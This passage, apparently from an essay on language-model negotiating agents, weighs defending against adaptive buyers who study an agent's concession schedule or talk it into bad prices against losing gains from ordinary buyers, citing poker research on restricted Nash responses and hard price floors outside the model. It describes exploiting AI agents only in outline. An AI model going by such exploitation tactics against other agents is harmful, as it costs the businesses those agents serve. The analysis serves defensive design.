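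More generally, suppose one agent earns *G* more than another from ordinary counterparts and *L* less from adaptive ones. The two agents earn the same on average when adaptive counterparts make up *G*/(*G* + *L*) of the total. The invented rules reduced earnings by 1.5 with ordinary buyers and increased them by 16.5 with the strongest attacker, so they raise average earnings if more than about 8% of buyers are that capable.

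If deals differ in size, *q* should be measured as a share of the money at stake. A tenth of suppliers may account for half of a company's spending, and those suppliers have the most reason to study its agent. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of *q* for a commercial negotiator, but an owner can still ask whether *q* is likely to be above or below the break-even point.

### Why the adaptive share may grow

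The value of *q* measured when a product is new may be too low later, because opponents gain more from studying the product as more customers use it. *Do Language Models Mix?* adds that wider use gives opponents more examples to learn from.

Its data show that separate copies of a model can behave very similarly. For five of the six models without a randomizer, two copies in the first player's role made the same choice at least 90% of the time when given the same prompt. Independent random choices would match half the time. Companies write different prompts for their negotiators, which should reduce the similarity, but an attack may exploit something the prompts have in common.

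The choice of agent also affects *q*. A buyer who learns the conceding seller's schedule pays 44, while the scripted buyers paid about 67 on average, so knowing the schedule saves about 23 per deal. Such knowledge saves nothing against the fixed-price seller. If a company picks the conceding seller because few buyers know its schedule, the other buyers have an incentive to learn it.

### When caution costs too much

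*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) notes that an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game can't be exploited but gives up profit it could have made from a weak, fixed opponent. A negotiator designed only for the strongest attacker could likewise miss many easy gains from ordinary customers.

Game theorists find a middle course with a method called a restricted Nash response. As *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) explains, the method assumes that the opponent follows a known fixed strategy with probability *p* and otherwise plays rationally, knowing of that assumption. In a zero-sum game, this is equivalent to maximizing (1 − *q*)*A* + *qW*, with *p* = 1 − *q*. Setting *p* to 0 gives an equilibrium strategy, and setting it to 1 gives the best response to the fixed opponent.

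Poker experiments suggest that accepting slightly more exploitability can greatly increase winnings. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) tested an approximate form of this method in Leduc Hold'em, a very small poker game. The method won more than twice as much from weak opponents as the best equilibrium strategy did, with almost no increase in exploitability. At *p* = 0.5, its exploitability could in theory equal its gain but rarely reached a tenth of it. Against opponents that already played nearly perfectly, however, exploitability could exceed the gain.

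The method needs a good model of the ordinary opponent and a game that a computer can largely solve, and free-text haggling has neither. Developers can still apply the principle by comparing several defenses on both *A* and *W*. If two defenses have similar worst found surplus after equal search effort, the one that earns more from ordinary counterparts is better.

### What a price limit guarantees

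In the invented example, code that correctly enforced a price floor of 40 would stop the remaining 2% of deals that lose money, whatever the buyer wrote. The developer could then report zero as a true lower limit on the seller's surplus. But the worst surplus found, 4.5, would hardly change, because most of the damage comes from sales at a small profit.

Developers can move more of the decision outside the model. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes a system in which conventional software calculates every price and the language model, if used at all, only writes the messages. This should stop a counterpart from talking the model into a bad price. But the software, like the conceding seller, follows concession rules based on the work of Faratin and colleagues, so a counterpart that learned those rules might still profit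 by waiting.

A limit above cost, such as 55, would protect part of the seller's share but, like a fixed price, would turn some buyers away.
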